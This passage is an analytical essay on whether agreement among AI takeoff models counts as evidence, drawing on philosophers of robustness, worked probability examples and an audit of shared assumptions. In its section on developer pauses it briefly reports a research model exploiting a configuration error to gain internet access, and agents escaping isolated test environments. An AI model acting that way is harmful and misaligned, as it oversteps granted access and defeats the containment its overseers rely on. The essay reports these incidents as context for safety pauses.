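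### Ruling out rival explanations

In 2018, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed that agreement is evidence when each new test rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. Harris (2025) illustrates this in *Robustness Reexamined* with one of Schupbach's examples. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. The motion might have come from water molecules hitting the grains, as Einstein later proposed, or from a sexual drive in the pollen.

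Both explanations fit what Brown saw, but only Einstein's molecular explanation predicts that inorganic grains will move in the same way. They did, which ruled out the rival explanation and supported Einstein's. Testing another kind of pollen would not have distinguished between the two.

The rival explanation for a model's result is often that one particular false assumption produces it. We can use the models already described to test several such suspicions about takeoff.

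| Suspected source of the result | Replacement | Does acceleration survive? | Does the singularity survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power law | *A* log *A* | Yes | No |
| Instantaneous feedback | Generations of fixed length | Yes, if their gains grow | No |
| Unlimited compute | A fixed amount of compute | Not if σ is below 1 | Not if σ is below 1 |
| Unlimited parallel work | A ceiling on useful research effort | Only if the ceiling rises fast enough | Only if the ceiling rises fast enough |

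On Schupbach's account, ten versions of the power law with different numbers provide little evidence, because they would all agree even if the power law itself were producing the result. A single version with separate generations provides more. The table also shows which suspicions remain, and for acceleration these are about compute and parallel work, which more mathematics cannot settle.

Harris (2025) objects that models differ from experiments in a way that Schupbach overlooks. Molecules can explain why pollen grains move, but a future acceleration of AI progress cannot explain why an equation produces acceleration today. To explain why two models agree, we need a longer hypothesis, that progress will accelerate and that both models are good enough, for reasons other than luck, to show whether it will.

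Now suppose that the two models make incompatible assumptions. Harris considers three attitudes that a modeller could take:

- If the modeller thinks the difference matters, at most one model can be good enough, so the longer hypothesis is false from the start.
- If the modeller thinks the difference does not matter, both models are bound to give the same result, so the second cannot rule anything out.
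- If the modeller is unsure, Harris argues that Schupbach's account still fails, because it fails in both of the cases that the modeller is unsure between.

The argument about the unsure modeller seems too quick. A modeller who gives each case a 50% chance gives some probability to both the longer hypothesis and its rival, that the result depends on the first model's assumption. The second model can then help to decide between them. But its agreement would mainly show that the difference between the models does not affect the result, which is not yet a reason to think that either model describes reality. Schupbach's account therefore works well for finding artefacts within models, but it does not justify inferring that the result holds in the world.

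Harris suggests another way agreement could count as evidence. In his example, a detective questions the people in a room, knowing that exactly one of them witnessed a murder but not which one. If person after person names the same suspect without colluding, it becomes more and more likely that the witness is among those who named that suspect.

Suppose one of ten people in a room witnessed a crime, but we don't know which one. There are five equally likely suspects, the witness tells the truth, and the other nine people guess at random. If three people name the same suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty rises from 20% to 44%. It rises to 60% if five people agree and 100% if all ten do. The agreement is excellent evidence even though no single explanation covers all ten answers, since nine of them are lucky guesses.

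Applied to models, this is a probabilistic version of Orzack and Sober's first case. The more varied the models that agree, the more likely it is that at least one of them is good enough. But the detective knows how many people are in the room, and nobody knows what share of the plausible takeoff models researchers have built. If they have all built similar models, even a large number may not include a good one.

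### Are models like measuring instruments?

Kuorikoski and colleagues (2010) also gave a probabilistic version of their argument, which treats models like independent measurements. Harris (2021) tests this comparison by imagining that she weighs herself on several scales from different manufacturers. If they all show 300 pounds, she should believe them. Her weight causes the readings, which explains why they agree, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for different faults to produce the same wrong number.

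A future takeoff doesn't cause the results of today's equations in the way that a person's weight causes the readings on two scales. Models of takeoff also share a mechanism by design, so learning that one of them produces acceleration gives us more reason to expect it from the next, whether or not acceleration will really happen. With the scales, however, if we already know the person's true weight, learning that the first scale is correct gives us no more reason to expect the second to be correct.

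Harris considers a weaker requirement, that the models' results be independent given whether the robust theorem is true. If we already knew that feedback causes acceleration, it would be less surprising that a second model with feedback also accelerates. But most models also share tractability assumptions, so their results would still be linked. She thinks models in completely different mathematical frameworks are the most likely to meet the requirement, but doubts that even these do.

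In *The Unity of Robustness*, Dethier defends the opposite view, that we should judge agreement among models by the same rules as agreement among experiments. We can use a radar gun or a model of gravity to find out how fast an object will be moving after falling for one second. Either can raise our confidence that the answer is about 10 metres per second, if we have good reason to trust it.

Dethier replies to critics who point out that competing models cannot all be true. Newton's physics and general relativity contradict each other, yet both give extremely accurate answers for a wide range of phenomena. Whether agreement among models is evidence depends on how their results are related, and incompatible assumptions do not settle this.

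He states the relationship with a theorem of probability. If *H* is a hypothesis and E₁ and E₂ are two results that support it, then

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) / P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = v × [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | H) / P(E₂ | not H)]

The left side is the factor by which the two results together multiply the odds of *H*. Each ratio in square brackets is the factor for one result alone. The remaining factor, *v*, compares how strongly the results are correlated if *H* is true with how strongly they are correlated if it is false. It equals 1 if the results are independent in both cases. If the models would tend to agree even when *H* is false, *v* is usually below 1 and their agreement is weaker evidence.

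The formula applies in the same way to results from experiments and results from models. Two radar guns with the same defect would also have a low *v*. Dethier uses a similar comparison to answer the objection that models provide no new data. Repeating an experiment reduces random error but cannot reveal a fault in the instrument, whereas using a different instrument can. Varying a model can likewise reveal a fault in the model, although it doesn't reduce random error.

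Dethier and Harris disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dethier claims that agreement confirms a hypothesis only if the models are appropriately varied, meaning *v* is not too small. Harris's objections are reasons to expect that models with a shared mechanism will often fail this condition.

Dethier also accepts that agreement among models is often weaker evidence in practice. As scientists learn more about something, they find more ways to measure it, but it gets harder to build different models that all fit what they know. They therefore tend to compare many models of things they understand poorly, and each of these models is weak evidence by itself. Takeoff is a clear case, because no takeoff model has a long record of correct predictions like the one that led scientists to trust the model of gravity.

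### An illustrative calculation

Harris (2021) points out that the probabilistic argument also relies on an unstated assumption that bad instruments give random readings, which rarely agree. But instruments that share a bias agree as reliably as good ones do. A calculation shows how much the possibility of shared bias can weaken agreement as evidence.

All the numbers here are invented. A takeoff is "fast" if at least three years of progress at the earlier pace happen within one year. Before we look at any models, the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.30. A model predicts a fast takeoff with probability 0.9 if takeoff will be fast, and with probability 0.3 if it will not.

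Each prediction of a fast takeoff then triples the odds, since 0.9/0.3 = 3. The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. If three models all predict a fast takeoff and their errors are independent, the odds rise to 0.43 × 27 ≈ 11.6, which is a probability of 0.92.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the models share an assumption that makes every one of them predict a fast takeoff, whatever the truth is. This chance is the same whether or not takeoff will be fast. The probability that *n* models all predict a fast takeoff becomes

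0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ if takeoff will be fast, and

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3ⁿ if it will not.

The probability that all three models predict a fast takeoff is about 0.86 if takeoff will be fast and 0.51 if it won't. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by 1.7 instead of 27, which makes its probability 0.42.

| Models, all predicting a fast takeoff | Probability if errors are independent | Probability with a 50% chance of a shared assumption | Chance that the shared assumption exists, given the agreement |
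|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 85% |
| 10 | Over 0.99 | 0.37 | 91% |
| 20 | Over 0.99 | 0.32 | 96% |

If the models may share an assumption that guarantees they all predict a fast takeoff, agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Even if takeoff will be fast, ten models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would all predict it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With the shared assumption, they would all predict it whether or not it was true. So the more models agree without exception, the more likely it is that the assumption is responsible, in which case their agreement is not evidence about takeoff speed.

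The final probability of a fast takeoff is a weighted average of two cases. After three models, there is an 80.8% chance that they share the assumption, which leaves the probability at 0.30, and a 19.2% chance that their errors are independent, which raises it to 0.92. The average is 0.42. After ten models, the chance that their errors are independent has fallen to 9.5%. The probability of a fast takeoff in that case is almost 1, but the case has so little weight that the average drops to 0.37. As more models are added, the average falls back towards 0.30.

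Dethier's formula gives the same results. If the models may share an assumption, one model multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.65, or about 1.46. Two such models would multiply them by 2.14 if *v* were 1, but here *v* is 0.78, so the factor is 1.66.

A single model that disagrees can therefore strengthen the evidence from the others. If nine models predict a fast takeoff and one does not, their shared assumption cannot be guaranteeing that prediction. The probability of a fast takeoff is then over 0.99, compared with 0.37 when all ten models predict one.

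Real takeoff models disagree about speed, so no shared assumption forces them all to predict a fast takeoff. But a shared assumption could still make them predict one too often. Suppose it gives each model a 90% chance of predicting a fast takeoff whatever the truth is. A dissenting model is then no longer a sign that the assumption is absent, and nine predictions out of ten raise the probability to only 0.46. Ten out of ten also give 0.46, so in this version more agreement hardly raises the probability, though it does not lower it.

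The calculation treats models like instruments with known error rates, the comparison Harris rejects. Nobody can check how often takeoff models are right, because no takeoff has happened. If her objection is correct, the 0.92 is unjustified even if the models share no assumption.

For those who accept the comparison, the chance of a shared assumption matters most. In the first version, with three agreeing models, lowering this chance from 50% to 10% raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 0.42 to 0.72. Keeping the chance at 50% and adding seven more agreeing models instead lowers the probability from 0.42 to 0.37.

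## The assumptions that takeoff models share

Agreement among takeoff models is weak evidence if they probably share an assumption that biases them all, so it helps to look for such assumptions directly. The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if it stays the same under several derivations that are at least partly independent. He warned in 1981, in a passage quoted by Houkes and colleagues, that robustness is illusory when people presume this independence "on less than definitive evidence".

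Complete independence is impossible because every test has to hold something fixed. Modellers keep the equation when they try different values of *r*, and they still assume that better AI speeds up research when they try different equations. An audit can show which shared assumptions remain and how much the conclusions depend on them.

### How to audit a set of models

In most takeoff models, developers improve software, better software supplies more research labour, this labour finds further improvements at a rate estimated from past data, and the company uses them immediately. Readers can compare models by writing out each one's feedback loop step by step and noting where the equation or number for each step comes from. If every model treats a step in the same way, readers can find or build a model that changes it and check whether the result still holds.

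| Assumption | Where it enters | Models that relax it | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number stands for capability | Software quality, *A* | Tadepalli's two kinds of returns, the AI Futures Model's two skills | Acceleration has to meet more conditions |
| Better software acts like more researchers | Research labour, *E* = *kA* | The AI Futures Model's research taste, Trammell's ceiling on parallel work | The value of *r* needed for acceleration changes |
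| Past returns hold at much higher growth rates | The constants λ and β | Trammell's ceiling on parallel work | Acceleration may be slower or may not happen |
| Growth in compute did not inflate the estimates | The data behind *r* | Forethought's adjustments, Whitfill and Wu's separate term for compute | *r* may fall below 1 |
| Developers go as fast as they can | No equation allows for a decision to stop | None of the models described so far | Depends on how long and how often they stop |

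### One number for capability

Software can improve by doing the same work with less compute or by doing work that no earlier system could do. GovAI combines both in *A* and says it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. Existing estimates of *r* measure how efficiently developers train AI, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns on both kinds of efficiency.

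Even the cost of running AI is hard to reduce to one number. GovAI cites a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Prices therefore halved every 3.8 months at the slowest and every 1.2 months at the fastest. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. A modeller who used these prices to set the initial pace could choose values that differ by a factor of three.

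In Tadepalli's model, capability returns and efficiency returns must both exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, so their average alone can be misleading. If efficiency returns were 0.9 instead of the central estimate of 1.07, the average would still be above 2, but progress would not accelerate.

The choice of scale can also make steady progress look like a takeoff. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) describes a model in which machine intelligence improves at a constant speed. People barely notice differences between machines far below human level, so they see a sudden leap when machines pass through the narrow human range.

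### Better software as more researchers

GovAI estimates how many researchers AI could replace by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and GovAI counts that many tokens as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could do the work of 20 million researchers, though GovAI allows that this figure could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems.

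Whether progress accelerates depends on how this workforce grows, not on its initial size. Suppose research labour is proportional to *A*^*m*, so it doubles *m* times whenever software quality doubles. Progress then accelerates if *m* × *r* is greater than 1. Most models set *m* to 1. With GovAI's *r* of 1.39, progress would not accelerate if *m* were below 0.72. But Forethought doubled its estimate of *r* because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. This is equivalent to keeping the original *r* and setting *m* to 2, so progress accelerates if the original *r* is above 0.5.

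The usual assumption could therefore make acceleration look either too likely or too unlikely. We can't find out which by comparing models that all set *m* to 1.

### Past returns at unprecedented speed

According to GovAI, full automation would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years if efficiency gains continued at their current pace. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much, at about 7% a year. If AI did it in two years, research labour would grow 35 times as fast, far outside the range for which economists have checked the growth equation. Because extra researchers can't speed up research without limit, the equation must fail at some point, but nobody knows where.

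Solomonoff's 1985 equations already assumed that feedback is instantaneous and that any number of researchers can work in parallel. Ord's and Trammell's papers, which showed how much depends on these assumptions, did not appear until 2026. Agreement among the models published in between could not have revealed either problem, because those models shared the assumptions.

Sandberg reports that Hamacher had already objected in 2006 that models like Moravec's and Kurzweil's ignored coordination problems, competition and the allocation of resources. But Hamacher proposed a model of prices instead of adding these obstacles to the growth equations, so he did not test whether growth would still be rapid with them included.

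### Estimates from years of growing compute

Ho and Whitfill may have attributed to software some gains that depended on growing compute. If a quarter of the measured doublings in software quality depended on growing compute, the true *r* would be a quarter lower. Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate, 1.2, would fall below 1 and change the result if this share exceeded 17%. The threshold is 28% for GovAI's average of 1.39 and 47% for the highest estimate, 1.9. Forethought's own adjustments for compute lower *r* by 58%, from 4 to 1.7. The same reduction, if applied directly, would put all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1.

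Whitfill and Wu avoid part of the problem by giving compute its own term in the equation. But their estimate of how well labour can replace compute comes from the same period, when compute was getting cheaper and companies had little reason to economise on it.

Several models, including GovAI's equation and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, also omit training data. GovAI cites a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. AI systems can generate their own training data in fields where they can quickly check their answers, such as mathematics, coding and much of AI research, but in biology they may need slow and expensive experiments. Models that omit data can't show whether a shortage would matter, even if they agree with each other.

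### Developers who never stop

Takeoff models usually describe how fast AI could improve, not how fast companies will choose to improve it. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". If a company slowed down on purpose, the forecast milestones would probably arrive later, but that would not prove the forecasts wrong.

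In 2026, some companies did slow down. OpenAI paused training of powerful models for two weeks in August (reported in the Russian magazine Профиль, *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, 2026) and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring of AI agents, which needs about 20% as much compute as the models it monitors. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

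OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

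These pauses were too short to change the results of most takeoff models. Even if OpenAI's two pauses, which total 25 days, had stopped all its research, fitting three years of AI progress into that year would have required software progress to speed up 6.4-fold instead of sixfold. With a fixed amount of compute, the extra monitoring would leave 17% less compute for AI researchers. Under Forethought's exponent of 0.3 on research labour, this would slow progress by about 5%, and neither the pauses nor the monitoring would change *r*.

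Regular pauses could matter more. If a company stopped for 11 days after every doubling of software quality, the time between doublings in GovAI's example would shrink towards 11 days instead of zero. This removes the singularity, but as many as 33 doublings could still fit into a year, more than the 27 needed for ten years of software progress. Three-month pauses would allow at most four doublings a year, half the number needed for three years of software progress. Developers could therefore prevent the compression claim from coming true, but only by pausing for much longer than OpenAI did in 2026.

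It is unclear whether companies would pause during a takeoff. OpenAI stopped because of a security problem, not because progress was too fast, and it restarted within two weeks. During a takeoff, a company would have more to lose by letting competitors catch up. But security might require longer pauses. When OpenAI tested its defences, AI agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from isolated environments. If more capable agents are harder to contain, pauses could get longer just as research speeds up, an effect the models have no term for.

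### A shared equation, shared data and shared authors

Models often share assumptions because they have a common origin. The growth equation comes from Jones, and most modellers changed only parts of it. GovAI uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r*, while Forethought starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, one of the fields that Ho and Whitfill studied. Many of the papers also share authors.

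| Author | Work on takeoff described so far |
|---|---|
| Davidson | The Full Takeoff Model, Forethought's simulation, the working paper on feedback between sectors, GovAI's briefing |
| Whitfill | The estimates of *r*, the model of compute bottlenecks, Cunningham and colleagues' paper on self-improvement |
| Trammell | The review of growth models, the limit on parallel work, Cunningham and colleagues' paper |
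| Korinek | The review of growth models, the working paper on feedback between sectors, GovAI's briefing |

Because of this overlap, someone who counts these papers as separate expert judgements will overestimate how many people reached those judgements independently. The overlap does not mean the authors are biased. Trammell and Whitfill have both published some of the most serious objections to a software explosion.

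People on opposite sides of the debate sometimes use the same data. Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research as a reason for doubt. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses the matching 18-fold rise in research effort to argue for rapid growth, because chips became about a million times better over the same period.

Sources can also disagree even when their numbers look similar. 80,000 Hours says that doubling investment in chips has produced a fivefold increase in computing power, and Forethought puts the past *r* for chip technology at about 5. But an *r* of 5 means that computing power doubles five times for each doubling of investment, which is a 32-fold increase, while a fivefold increase corresponds to an *r* of only about 2.3.

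### Credentials for a whole family of models

Houkes and Vaesen argue that a family of related models needs its own credentials, meaning both a good match with data and a believable mechanism, and that robustness analysis can't supply them. If we doubt the family, agreement among its members should not remove that doubt.

Some researchers model how new technologies replace old ones as competition, using equations similar to those for rival species. In 1995, Saviotti and Mani used such equations to simulate many technologies at once. When competition was strong, technologies disappeared at least as fast as new ones arrived. This result held for a range of growth rates and strengths of competition.

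Suppose we observe that mobile phone models disappear quickly. The simulation does not show that competition is the reason. Other models, in which consumers imitate one another or old technologies fall into disrepair, match the spread of technologies just as well. We need a separate reason to think that competition is the main mechanism before we can learn anything about phones from the robust result.

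Evidence supports Jones's equation for human research at ordinary growth rates, but not for research labour that grows tenfold a year. Sandberg also describes a rival model by Hanson, who found that three periods of exponential growth fit two million years of world output better than a curve that accelerates towards infinity. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years in the industrial era.

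In Hanson's account, growth is roughly steady within each era and then jumps to a rate about a hundred times higher. AI might bring another such jump, after which growth would be steady again. The feedback equation instead predicts continuing acceleration if *r* is above 1. Trying more values of *r* would not help us choose between these two kinds of model.

### Selection in both directions

Sandberg surveyed models of rapid technological growth, from rough sketches to detailed economic theories. He concluded that the most solid finding was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. Any quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, and a slight extra advantage from being larger is often enough to make growth superexponential or singular.

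Explosive growth is easy to produce in a model because of the mathematics, whoever chooses the equations, so we learn little when another model produces it. Sandberg thought the real issue was whether models that closely match reality can also produce it.

He also found that economists often chose equations that rule out explosive growth. Hakenes and Irmen, for example, studied the same power law that most takeoff models use, with knowledge in place of software quality. They rejected exponents above 1 because these lead to a singularity, and exponents below 1 because knowledge would then have started from zero at some date in the past. That left only an exponent of 1, which gives exponential growth. Sandberg objected that a simplified model does not have to hold for all time.

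People who expect a singularity make the opposite choice. Hawkins fitted a formula to five major changes in human thought and found that such changes would come ever faster until about 2053. Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe and fitted an S-curve to them, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade.

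The share of published models that explode therefore partly reflects what modellers considered plausible. Selection in both directions doesn't cancel out. If half of all modellers rejected every equation that produces an explosion and the other half rejected every equation that doesn't, half of the published models would explode, whatever the truth about AI.

### Three appeals to agreement

One commenter in an online discussion wrote that the best quantitative models suggest an AI explosion will happen. The commenter had seen about half a dozen models of varying quality and considered Davidson's the best.

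The commenter does not say how the models differ. Houkes and colleagues describe robustness analysis as starting with one model and changing it systematically. Comparing half a dozen models that someone happens to have read may not test the assumptions that matter most. Davidson's model, for instance, assumes that when AI takes over people's tasks, they move to other tasks without delay. Davidson was also less certain than the commenter. He put the chance that software alone would set off accelerating progress at about 65%, and his median guess was that the acceleration would last for two to three orders of magnitude.

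Another example is a simulation built in response to three criticisms of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Critics say the argument assumes that intelligence is a single ability, that advanced AI is a single system, and that there is no acceleration before AI reaches human level. The simulation drops all three assumptions and still produces an explosion.

This is a better test, because each change answers a specific objection. But the simulation still modelled the progress of civilisation as a whole, so it could not show whether one project would pull ahead. It also produced explosions with a fixed budget and a fixed number of scientists. This surprised the author, who had understood that past growth accelerated because a richer economy could support more researchers. Given Sandberg's finding, it would be worth checking whether the simulation had increasing returns built in. The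 author had not yet examined the results systematically, and suspected that some of the curves might level off.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that the case for acceleration is "more robust than most people realise". It argues that if better algorithms do not set off an explosion, investment in chips might, and if chips aren't enough, robots could build more robots. Any one of these feedback loops might be enough, so the conclusion can hold even if the others fail.

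The article assumes throughout that AI capabilities will continue to advance until AI can replace human workers. It states this assumption explicitly and adds that most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that such AI is impossible. Its case therefore doesn't depend on which particular feedback loop works, but it does depend on AI becoming able to replace people.

Forethought's estimates for its three loops show how much shared causes of failure can matter. If the loops had independent chances of success of 50%, 65% and 80%, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 96%. Forethought's estimate for all three together is only about 90%, even though the loops strengthen one another. The lower figure makes sense only if the loops can fail for the same reason.

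80,000 Hours also uses "acceleration" to mean several things. In one calculation it cites, robots that cost less than $10,000 raise economic growth to 30% a year. That would transform the world, but constant 30% growth is exponential, so it does not meet the test for the economy claim. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth rises to 20% after five years and 50% after fifteen, so the economy does accelerate. The article's slower scenarios take 5 to 20 years, so they provide little support for the compression claim.

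### What a good replacement can answer

Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that replacing a false assumption can still answer an objection to it. How much we learn from this depends on how seriously we took the objection. The simulation's author had never given the three criticisms much weight, and so called the explosion only a somewhat interesting result. A critic who thought the explosion probably depended on treating intelligence as a single ability should have learned more from it.

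In the retraining variant of its takeoff model, Forethought included the delay that arises if a company can't use better software until it has trained new AI systems. The chance of three years of progress in one year stayed at 57%, so this delay alone is not a reason to reject the forecast.

They could reply that the variant lets training runs keep getting shorter, while real ones may have a minimum length. The earlier example with a one-month minimum supports this narrower objection, because by Forethought's count it yields less than three years of AI progress in one year.
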